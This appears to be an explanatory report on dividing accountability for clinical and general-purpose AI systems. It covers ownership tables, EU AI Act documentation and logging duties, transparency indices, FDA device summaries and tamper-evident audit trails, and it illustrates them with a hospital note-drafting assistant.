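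*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups with 19 people connected with the Texas Medical Center in Houston, including clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates. Participants disagreed about accountability for AI. Some wanted developers, health systems, administrators and clinicians to share it. One clinician described a health system that installs a model and forgets it. If the model breaks six months later and doctors start prescribing wrongly, the clinician argued, the organisation that failed to monitor it is accountable too.

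Others wanted the clinician to carry most of the responsibility, since the AI only supports her decision. They worried that sharing responsibility would leave patients unsure who is responsible for their care, and that clinicians would catch fewer mistakes if they did not have to answer for them. A bioethicist argued that if the clinician is not responsible, the AI must be, but the hospital or the vendor could be responsible instead. The worry about catching fewer mistakes is more serious, but the focus groups did not test this prediction. Because the study had so few participants, all from one medical complex, it is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many people hold each view.

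Patients may be less confused than these participants feared. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026), a study of AI in radiology and cancer care, describes a survey in which men undergoing prostate MRI scans held hospitals responsible first, then radiologists, then developers. If other patients think similarly, the hospital is the obvious place for them to complain, whatever the suppliers have agreed among themselves.

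The two positions may be compatible, because a patient needs one organisation that must answer her, and the people behind it need separate duties. The hospital group can be that organisation, promising every affected patient an explanation and collecting what it needs from the vendor and the model company. The one duty the parties can usefully share is to take part in a joint investigation, and even that works better if one named person convenes it.

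The Australian Government's *Accountability* guidance similarly says that when a public agency uses AI to make a decision, the agency or the official who makes the decision should remain accountable throughout the system's life. It asks agencies to consider whether that official can override the AI, what the official needs to know about its limits, and what record the official will keep of their reasoning. Agencies should also settle what tests will apply if the system's use changes. Under this guidance, an agency can't send a welfare claimant to a software company for an answer, but whether the agency can get one from the company still depends on the contract.

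### A written chain before deployment

A hospital can require this division of duties before it uses the system. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, propose that nobody should authorise a clinical AI system until a document sets out the chain of accountability. The document would name who is accountable for developing, integrating, locally validating and monitoring the model, reviewing incidents and training users, and who has the authority to suspend the system. It would also define the hand-offs between them, their reporting duties and how to raise an alarm when performance deteriorates or a patient is harmed.

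The main advantage of assigning duties before deployment is that the hospital can still walk away, so the vendor has a reason to accept duties it might resist once a contract is running. Giving the monitoring officer authority to suspend the system is also useful, because an officer who finds a fault but has to wait for a committee may leave the system running for weeks.

Yang and colleagues work through an example that closely resembles the hospital case, in which a large medical centre buys an assistant that drafts notes inside its electronic health record. They call for regular reports on performance for different groups of patients, training in the assistant's limits, and a named person at the hospital to lead monitoring. The main vulnerability they identify is that the vendor may update the model and make it worse for some patients without the hospital noticing in time. A single approval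 before launch would not catch this, so they also make continued use depend on monitoring.

Yang and colleagues concede that a large academic hospital can handle this work more easily than a community hospital, and that strict requirements could shut out smaller developers without making patients much safer. They also warn that paperwork may take staff away from patient care. A small clinic could limit itself to one page naming who monitors the system, who can stop it and whom to call at the vendor. The page would omit much of the detail but include what the clinic would need first in an emergency.

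### Dividing duties inside one company

Naming "the vendor" or "the model company" as owner still leaves the problem of many hands inside that company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which model providers can use to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the AI Act, shows how to address it. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. These models can create "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm from their most powerful capabilities.

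Measure 8.1, whose text appears in *AI Act Documents*, requires companies that sign the code to allocate four responsibilities for that risk. It also describes an arrangement that creates a presumption of compliance:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
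| Ownership | Managing the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work, including through risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assurance where appropriate |

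Suppose the head of research wants to release a model, but tests of its hacking ability are inconclusive. She owns the risk, so she can't dismiss it as a matter for the safety team. The chief risk officer, who has no release target to meet, can challenge her. The auditor checks whether the process worked, and the board committee hears from someone other than the people who want to launch. All four deal with the same risk, but each answers for a different task, so the arrangement is compatible with CoSAI's principle.

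The code is also looser in that it allows several executives to own the risk, each passing narrower duties to managers below. If the head of research trained the model and the head of product connected it to new tools, they could still dispute which of them should have foreseen what it did with those tools. A company that wants to avoid this has to decide for itself where each executive's responsibility ends.

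Smaller companies can follow a lighter version, in which a single board member may oversee the risk and the board reviews the process periodically. Only the version for larger companies explicitly bans combining monitoring with product work. Companies of any size must give the people they name enough staff, money, information and computing power, because a chief risk officer without access to test results can do little to manage risk. They must also promote a healthy risk culture, and the code suggests indicators of one, such as anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns.

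The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides implementation priorities and a detailed checklist. The safety framework that the code requires from each company must also describe how the company allocates responsibility, so the AI Office can compare the documented allocation with who actually made a decision.

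The Office has been able to act on what it finds since 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that it still cannot see some of the most important judgements, such as what a company counts as "safe" or when it decides to stop testing. Providers do not have to disclose these as decisions. A company could fill all four posts and keep no record of who decided to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would expose them without dictating how companies make them.

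### The ownership table for the hospital assistant

The hospital group can combine these ideas in one table. The table applies if the group buys the assistant as a finished service and does not edit the templates. It does not change anyone's legal duties.

| Duty | Accountable | Who supports | Hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the language model's weaknesses and version changes | Model company | Vendor reports faults | Notice to the vendor before each new version |
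| Make the assembled assistant, including its templates, produce adequate drafts | Vendor's head of product | Model company | Release notes and omission rates to the group before each update |
| Deliver complete test results from the health record | Health record supplier | Group's IT team | Alert to clinics when results fail to load |
| Test the assistant locally before use and after each update | Group's chief medical information officer | Vendor gives test access | Signed results to the chief medical officer |
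| Approve each clinic that uses it | Group's chief medical officer | Clinical leaders | Written approval naming the clinic, version and conditions |
| Give clinicians time and training to check drafts | Group's director of primary care | Vendor supplies training material | Clinicians report schedules that leave too little time |
| Correct and sign the note, and order follow-up | Treating clinician | Clinic staff | Orders to the clinic's tracking list |
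| Watch for missed follow-ups and suspend the assistant if necessary | Group's head of patient safety | Vendor; clinicians | Same-day notice to clinics and vendor |

The chief medical officer approves the rollout, and somebody else can stop it, because a person who championed a purchase may be slow to see its faults. This separation borrows from Measure 8.1. In a smaller group, one manager might hold several of these duties, but it is worth giving approval and suspension to different people if possible.

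In the earlier example, a cluster of patients had abnormal results that nobody followed up. Suppose the vendor had shortened the follow-up field in an update, nobody at the group retested the assistant, and clinicians had about a minute to check each draft. The head of product then answers for the template, the chief medical information officer for the missing test, and the director of primary care for the schedule. The clinician answers for the note she signed, but it would be unfair to judge her before asking whether the director gave her enough time to read it. If the affected clinics have no written approval for the assistant, the chief medical officer must also explain how they came to use it.

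### Writing the table into contracts

CoSAI sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties, and leaves these to regulation, contracts and internal policy. In Bovens's terms, a finished table identifies an actor but no forum or sanction, so the parties have to add both. A useful clause in the vendor's contract would state the duty, the evidence that the vendor has met it, the deadline and the remedy. For example, the vendor might have to send omission rates two weeks before each update. If it didn't, the group could refuse the update and withhold part of the fee.

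The hospital group buys from the vendor and probably has no contract with the model company, so it can't enforce a promise from the model company to give advance notice of changes. It has to require the vendor to obtain that promise and pass the notices on. If the model company refuses, the group should learn this before signing, because the vendor will then be accountable for changes it wasn't warned about.

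CoSAI's timetable has three phases. In the first 30 days, the organisation lists its AI systems, maps its suppliers to the layers, reviews past incidents and contracts, and begins negotiating with vendors. The second phase takes 90 days. In the first month, the organisation updates its contracts and sets up a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each layer. In the second month, it puts controls, monitoring and training in place, and in the third it rehearses incidents with its vendors. The last phase takes 12 months and consists of regular reviews, including quarterly meetings with the other parties.

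The committee is sensible because it puts someone inside the organisation in charge of each layer, even those that outside companies run. The timetable for renegotiating contracts looks optimistic. A hospital group might renegotiate with a small vendor in two months, but a large model company has little reason to change its standard terms for one indirect customer. Groups that buy together would have more influence. Where a supplier will not change its terms, the organisation should record the gap and assign someone inside to manage it, for instance by testing more often.

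### Whether such tables change outcomes

Nobody appears to have measured whether an ownership table prevents harm or speeds up repairs. CoSAI promises faster responses from vendors and an end to "finger-pointing during incidents", but offers no data for either. Yang and colleagues present their framework as a viewpoint that still needs validation, and the joint model also has no empirical support yet.

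The wider literature has the same weakness. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models. It found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring them, and that the field has no shared metrics for accountability. Without shared metrics, there is no common basis for comparing a hospital that has a table with one that doesn't.

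There is better evidence that the problem exists. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies alongside US rules for AI in hospitals and identified unclear accountability as one of four critical gaps. That supports assigning duties but cannot show that a table of duties is enough to make people carry them out.

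The case for tables therefore rests mainly on reasoning. A duty with no owner is easy to neglect, and a table costs little compared with the system it covers. A hospital group could gather some evidence by rehearsing an incident before it introduces the table and again a few months later. Late on a Friday, staff would receive an invented report of a missed follow-up, and the group would measure how long they take to reach somebody able and willing to switch the assistant off.

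## Writing the documents that travel with the system

Most of the hand-offs in the hospital group's ownership table are documents, such as a notice of a new model version, a signed test result or a written approval. Their contents affect who must answer for a later failure. Suppose the assistant misses test results that arrive during a visit. If the vendor warned of this and the hospital group rolled the assistant out with no way of catching those results, the group has to explain why. If the vendor knew and kept quiet, the vendor has to explain the failure, because the group could not guard against a fault it had no means of discovering. If nobody knew, the question is whether the vendor should have tested for it.

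Users can learn about a system's limit from its documentation and still be unable to act on it. If a clinician has no time to act on a warning, the warning shifts little responsibility to her and rather more to whoever set her schedule.

The parties produce the main documents in roughly this order:

| Document | Who writes it | Who relies on it | What it can settle later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Data supplier, or whoever assembled the data | Model company; vendor | Whether the data covered patients like the one harmed |
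| Model card or system card | Model company | Vendor | Whether the model's weakness was known |
| Bill of materials | Vendor | Vendor's engineers; hospital IT staff | Which components and versions were in use |
| Technical documentation | Vendor | Regulators; outside assessment bodies | Why the vendor judged the assistant good enough |
| Instructions for use | Vendor | Hospital group; clinicians | Whether the user was told of a limit |
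| Impact assessment | Hospital group | Its leaders; sometimes a regulator | Whether the group foresaw the harm |
| Release approval | An executive at the vendor, then the group's chief medical officer | Staff who run and monitor the assistant | Who accepted the risk, and on what evidence |

### Describing the data, the model and the components

A dataset description, often called a datasheet, records where the data came from, whom it covers, how people selected and labelled it, and what is missing. The hospital's vendor adapted its model with visit notes from other clinics. If those clinics recorded follow-up tests in a separate system, the assistant would have learned from their notes to leave follow-up out. One line in the datasheet about the separate system would have given the vendor a reason to test for this omission.

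A model card is a short account of a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card covers the model together with its safeguards and tools. The difference matters for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from its model. The hospital's assistant is simpler, but the same reasoning applies. Only the vendor, not the model company, can measure how often drafts omit a follow-up, because that depends on the vendor's template and the link to the health record.

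EU law requires two sets of documents for general-purpose models, a fuller one for the authorities and a shorter one for companies that build on the model. The minimum contents of the shorter set, listed in Annex XII of the AI Act, include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its input and output formats and some information about its training data. The list includes neither test results nor known failures. But the article that refers to the annex requires the documents to give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a vendor building on the model has grounds to ask for more and can specify what it needs in its written agreement with the model company.

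A bill of materials for an AI system lists its models, datasets, software libraries and outside services, with the version of each. It doesn't cover quality, but if a model company announces a fault in one version, a hospital's IT staff can look up which of their systems use that version. This works only if each entry is exact, because companies that host models sometimes replace a model without changing the product name. A list with only the product name could be wrong within weeks.

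### Technical documentation and instructions for use

The technical documentation is the provider's case that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act. The provider must write it before sale, keep it up to date and hold it for the authorities for ten years. Annex IV, in the text consolidated by Osborne Clarke, sets out the contents. These are among the most useful to an investigator:

- how the provider used or changed pre-trained models from other companies
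- the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- accuracy for specific groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
- why the chosen performance measures suit this system
- changes made over the lifecycle

The requirement to justify the performance measures could have exposed the problem in the hospital case. If the vendor scored drafts only on overall accuracy, someone at the company would have had to defend that choice in writing. A regulator could then question whoever signed the test report.

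The hospital group has no general right under the Act to read this file, which exists mainly for regulators and assessment bodies. The group can use the contract to ask for parts of the file, and would find the test report on omissions more useful than the description of the software architecture.

The deployer does receive instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe how people should oversee the system, what maintenance it needs, including updates, and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups.

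Investigators can compare the signed test report with the instructions to learn what the vendor knew. If the report contains a high omission rate that the instructions leave out, the vendor knew of the limit and did not tell the user. If neither document mentions omissions, the vendor may never have checked for them.

### Impact assessment and release approval

The instructions describe the system in general, whereas an impact assessment deals with one organisation's use of it. Under Article 27, a deployer that has to assess the effect on fundamental rights must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, and who is likely to be affected. It must also set out the specific risks to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

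Article 27 applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, so it would not cover an assistant that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The hospital group could still use the same headings, and might notice, for example, that patients with many test results are more likely to have one lost. Deployers covered by the article must also update the assessment when its elements change. The hospital group's use of the assistant spread beyond the first clinics, and updating the assessment then would have made somebody reconsider which patients were at risk.

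The vendor and the hospital group each need a release approval. The vendor's includes the EU declaration of conformity, which it issues under its "sole responsibility" with the signatory's name and function. The declaration covers compliance with the law but is not evidence that the assistant suits a particular clinic, so the group's chief medical officer has to make a separate decision. A useful approval names the version and the clinic, lists the evidence the officer read and the remaining risks, and gives a date or event that will trigger a new decision.

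Some of these decisions concern technical settings. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a check that compares the claims in a model's output with reference documents and scores how well the documents support them. In their example, the documents support three of four claims, giving a score of 0.75. This is below the deployment's threshold of 0.85, so the output goes to a human reviewer. With a threshold of 0.7, it would have passed. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but produces more false alarms, so Chaturvedi and colleagues want a record of the reasons for choosing it. The approval should also state which errors such a check can find, because every sentence in a visit note may be well supported even if the note omits the follow-up test.

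### Telling a usable limit from a disclaimer

If a documented limit moves responsibility to the reader, authors have an incentive to list every limit they can think of. The vendor could protect itself with an entry like this one:

> The assistant may occasionally omit relevant information. Users must review all drafts before signing.

This is true, but it would be equally true of almost any drafting software. The reader learns nothing about which drafts to distrust or what to look for. A usable entry might read as follows, with invented figures:

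> Version 3.2 can omit follow-up for an abnormal test result from the plan. In a test on 400 adult primary care visits that needed such follow-up, 24 drafts (6%) omitted it. The risk is highest when a result arrives during the visit, because the assistant reads the record only once, at the start. Of 60 drafts from such visits, 15 (25%) omitted the follow-up. The test did not include children or visits with an interpreter. Before signing, open the results list and check that the plan covers every abnormal result. This took clinicians in the test about 40 seconds. Do not use the assistant when the results feed is down. The vendor will send new figures before any update that changes the plan section.

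The vendor calculated the 6% using only the visits in which an omission could do harm. Dividing the same 24 omissions by all visits, including those with nothing to follow up, would have given a much lower rate. The entry also gives clinicians a specific check that takes a known amount of time, and the cause of the omissions, so they know when to be most careful.

With this entry, the parties can divide responsibility more precisely. If the group keeps the assistant running while the results feed is down, the group is responsible for the consequences. If a clinician has time to open the results list and doesn't, she has to explain why. But if the group allows one minute for each draft, this check takes two-thirds of that time, and the director of primary care can no longer claim to have been unaware that the schedule was too tight.

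The vendor also remains responsible for the omissions. If reading the record a second time would prevent most of them, publishing the 25% rate does not excuse the vendor from fixing the fault, because Article 15 still requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

The Act also limits what a provider can achieve by prohibiting certain uses. The instructions must cover risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The provider must also design human oversight with such misuse in mind. A vendor that advertises time savings can foresee that some clinicians will skim the drafts, so an instruction not to skim them is a weak defence.

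A document's length is a poor guide to its usefulness. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that public summaries of AI medical devices can contain a lot of technical and procedural detail but give outsiders little basis for assessing the device. It is more practical to check whether a reader could do anything differently after reading each stated limit, and whether the author gives any evidence for it. Comparing the limits with the sales material also helps. If the brochure shows the assistant in a children's clinic but the document says it hasn't been tested with children, the vendor appears to be promoting a use while disclaiming it.

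### How complete the documents are

The best-known measure for model companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled public information on the other six. The average score was about 41, and scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

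The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed many of the 100 items and added new companies, some of which scored poorly. Some companies did become less open, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

For a buyer, the gaps in testing are probably more serious than the average score. Most companies disclosed tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often in too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being good at the task, so the hospital's vendor can't tell from a model card alone how much a high score means. The three companies that scored highest on the index all sell mainly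 to businesses. Business customers may be better at demanding answers, although the index can't show that this is the reason.

Agents have even thinner documentation. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents, including eight about safety. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. The share was highest, at 66%, for agents sold to businesses to automate office work. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card for the agent itself, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The figures cover only public documents, and some customers may receive more under a confidentiality agreement.

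Companies that sell tools for building agents often leave safeguards to the customer. One of them, HubSpot, reported that an outside firm had tested its agent product's security, but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, with neither able to see all of the other's part. Documents are most needed in this situation, because a customer that takes on the safeguards without any test results accepts a risk it cannot estimate.

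Medical devices might be expected to do better, because a regulator examines the evidence before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of that evidence for each device it clears. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023, and found that much was missing:

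| Information | Share of summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Number of people or cases in the study | 53.3% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 71.8% |
| Performance by sex, age, ethnicity or another group | 91.3% |
| Demographic make-up of the study population | 95.5% |

Summaries from 2021 onwards were more likely than earlier ones to assess performance for different groups (19.3% against 2.5%), but less likely to report the results of a safety assessment (13.4% against 36.8%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Without both figures, a hospital cannot estimate how many errors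 its staff will have to catch.

Even a complete summary would rarely show whether patients do better with a device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Their search relied partly on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some studies. They caution that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, since the FDA has unpublished information. Hospitals, however, have to decide using the information they can read.

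New York City has tried to compel publication. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no summary therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

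The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of how the city enforces the law suggests that the city could not tell either. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied largely on complaints, though applicants seldom know that software has screened them. A duty to publish therefore needs somebody to check for missing documents, and that check would be much easier if employers outside the law had to say so.

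### Whether documents change what people do

There is little direct evidence that better documents lead to better decisions. An early study of the question, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The sections on limitations and evaluation were among those most often left empty. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads rose moderately afterwards. This gives developers who want users some reason to write a card, but it does not show whether anyone read the limitations or avoided a use because of them.

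*Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) came closer to studying decisions. Boyd gave engineers a dataset with ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those who also had a datasheet were more likely to notice the problems. The study was small and covered a single exercise, and noticing a problem is easier than delaying a product because of it.

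Neither study involved buyers such as hospitals, and many hospitals seem not to check the claims they receive. Conteh and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of hospitals that had adopted AI tested its accuracy and 57% tested it for bias. In another survey they cite, only 44% of hospitals tested for bias locally, even though they used models from the supplier of their health record system. If the instructions give an omission rate of 6% but the rate in a hospital's clinics is 12%, the hospital will not discover the difference unless it measures the rate itself.

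## Keeping records that show who did what

When a hospital measures its own omission rate, the result applies only to the version it tested. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

The hospital group's safety office would have to search vendor documents, health record settings, developers' tools and old emails to learn what was running when a clinician missed a follow-up. An audit trail collects this information in one place as events happen. The design by Ojewale and colleagues is a good guide to what the trail should contain.

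### What goes into the trail

Developers already use version control to record who changed the code, and experiment trackers to record which data and settings produced a model. These tools usually leave out who approved a release, on what conditions and why. Ojewale and colleagues therefore record three kinds of human decision in the same sequence as the technical events. An approval authorises a step, and a waiver permits a limited exception to a normal control. An attestation is a statement somebody vouches for, such as that a licence allows the vendor to train on certain notes.

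| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Data sources, filtering, dataset versions, training settings, test results | Approval to start training; exceptions for particular data; decision to release |
| Choosing a model | Exact version, how the buyer obtained it, licence limits | Who chose it, for which uses, and who owns it in production |
| Adapting and testing | Data, code and prompt versions; what the tests covered | Permission to use the data; approval for release, with conditions |
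| Deployment | Which version and settings went live, where and when; rollbacks | Approval to go live; limits of a pilot; who may change the system |
| Operation | Amount of use, regular checks, triggered safeguards, updates | Who handled an incident, what evidence they read and what they decided |

Waivers are easy to overlook. Suppose the vendor sends an urgent security update on a Friday, and the group's chief medical information officer lets it go live before the local test. Her waiver would give the reason, cover that version only and expire on Wednesday. If nobody ever runs the test, investigators can see that she postponed it deliberately and that somebody let the deadline pass.

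Every entry has the same basic fields:

- an identifier for the entry, and others for the model, dataset and deployment it concerns
- the time, the system, and the person or program that acted
- the type of event and its details
- a code that links the entry to the one before it, and optionally a signature

The record of a decision also needs to include its reasons, its scope and references to the evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log holds. For example, if the entries don't identify the clinic, nobody can tell whether a draft came from a clinic that had permission to use the assistant.

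### Capturing, storing and using the entries

Ojewale and colleagues divide the work into three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software attached to existing tools send an entry for each event. The training program reports each run, the deployment software reports each new version or setting, and a component in front of the assistant reports each request. People enter their own decisions through a short form.

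The storage layer keeps the entries in a file or database that writers can add to but not edit. The use layer lets an auditor check that nobody has altered the trail, filter it by deployment and date, compare two releases and export the relevant part. The trail can also log who looked at which evidence.

Software can check some rules. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a high-risk sector could require an approval entry before any entry for a completed deployment. With that rule, the hospital group would have received an alert as soon as the assistant spread to a clinic that the chief medical officer had not approved, months before the safety office noticed missed follow-ups.

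The researchers built part of this design as an open-source Python library, showing that developers can add such a trail to common tools with few changes to their code. The library is a prototype, and the researchers did not test whether it helps investigators work faster or reach better conclusions.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

The usual protection against tampering is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fixed-length code called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it.

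Suppose the vendor hosts one trail to which both companies add entries. The digests below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 February: the vendor's head of product chooses language model 5.1 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14 April: the chief medical officer approves release 3.1 for two clinics | 7c1e | b802 |
| 3 | 9 June: a vendor engineer shortens the follow-up field in the prompt template | b802 | 45fa |
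| 4 | 22 September: the head of patient safety opens an incident over missed follow-ups | 45fa | e9d3 |

Entry 1 has no previous digest, so the software uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. It calculates entry 1's digest, 7c1e, from that word and the contents of the entry. It then copies 7c1e into entry 2 and calculates b802 from the contents of entry 2, including the copied digest. It repeats this step for entries 3 and 4, so the last digest, e9d3, depends on the contents of all four entries.

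Suppose someone at the vendor edits entry 3 to say that the engineer corrected a spelling mistake. An auditor who recalculates the digest gets 90bd, which does not match the stored 45fa. If the editor also replaces the stored digest with 90bd, it will not match the 45fa that entry 4 still contains.

But the vendor hosts the whole trail, so it can edit entry 3 and recalculate every later digest in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will pass every check. Changing the last entry is even easier, because no later entry contains its digest. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. A chain alone revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry. It revealed none of ten internally consistent alternative histories.

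The remedy, which engineers call anchoring, is to deposit digests regularly with somebody the keeper does not control. In the same test, comparison with the outside digests revealed all ten alternative histories. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, which they consider worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. A hospital and its vendor could use email instead. If the vendor emails the latest digest to the group every night, the group can later prove that a rewritten chain differs from the original. Changes made before that night's email would still escape notice.

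Anchoring does not reveal omissions. If the vendor never records the template change, the trail consists of entries 1, 2 and 4, and every digest matches. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this for a simple model in which the audited party can leave out events. That party's own entries cannot establish that every action followed a rule, however well it signs, chains and anchors them. Financial auditors look for omissions by starting from outside evidence, such as a customer's confirmation, and checking for the matching entry in the company's books. Similarly, the hospital group could have its health record system log the template used for each draft, then check for template changes missing from the vendor's trail.

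### Linking records between companies

Each company will usually keep its own trail, since the vendor won't want to show its training records to customers and the hospital can't hand over patient notes. Ojewale and colleagues propose linking the trails with signed references. A reference gives the location and number of an entry in another company's trail, along with a few facts safe to share, such as the model version and the digest of a document. The company signs the reference with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

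Suppose the vendor tests release 3.2 and sends the group a signed reference containing the digest of the full test report. The chief medical information officer copies the reference into her own entry when she accepts the release. After the incident, the vendor gives the report to an investigator, who calculates its digest. If it matches the digest in her entry, the report hasn't changed since the group accepted the release. If the vendor has since added a warning about omissions, the digests will differ.

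The reference proves that a report existed, but it does not show that the report was accurate or give anyone a right to read it. The group therefore needs a contract clause that obliges the vendor to keep the report and produce it after an incident.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, in the text consolidated by Osborne Clarke, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces to a database. These systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

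For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't mention approvals, waivers or protection against tampering, so a vendor could comply with a log far less complete than the trail described above. Standards may add some detail, but the two main ones on logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still drafts in September 2026, according to Zhao.

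Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different one. Six months is short for the hospital case. A patient whose scan showed a small growth might learn of the missed follow-up a year later, when the technical documentation would still exist but the log of her visit might not. The group therefore has good reason to agree on a longer period with the vendor.

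Deployers only have to keep logs that are "under their control", and if the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the group may hold almost no logs itself. A regulator can demand access to the vendor's logs, but these articles give the group no such right. The instructions for use must, where relevant, explain how deployers can collect and store logs, and the group should try the process before signing the contract. The model company's records of requests are probably outside these rules, because the duty covers logs generated by the high-risk system. The vendor would have to obtain those records through its written agreement with the model company.

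### What AI agents add

The hospital's assistant only drafts text. If it could also order repeat blood tests, investigators would need to know which program placed each order, on whose authority, and what the laboratory replied. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight groups of fields for every action an agent takes:

| Field | Example for a repeat blood test |
|---|---|
| Intent | The order the model proposed |
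| Policy check | Whether the order passed the rule against duplicates, and which version of the rule applied |
| Human approval | Who approved the order, when, and what the screen asked |
| Execution | The request the software actually sent |
| Effects | The laboratory's reply, or an error |
| Context | The results and documents the agent had used; whether this was a live or a test system |
| Code | The versions of the agent and its tools |
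| Delegation | Who or what asked the agent to act, and within what limits |

Records need separate fields for intent, approval and execution because the three can differ. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between approved and executed actions among the risks that records should cover. In the earlier example of duplicate orders, a clinician might have approved one blood test while the software sent six requests.

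The delegation field matters when agents pass work to each other. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log records only the call, investigators will blame the second agent and never find out who started the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for these records. Developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents keeps the trail coherent across companies.

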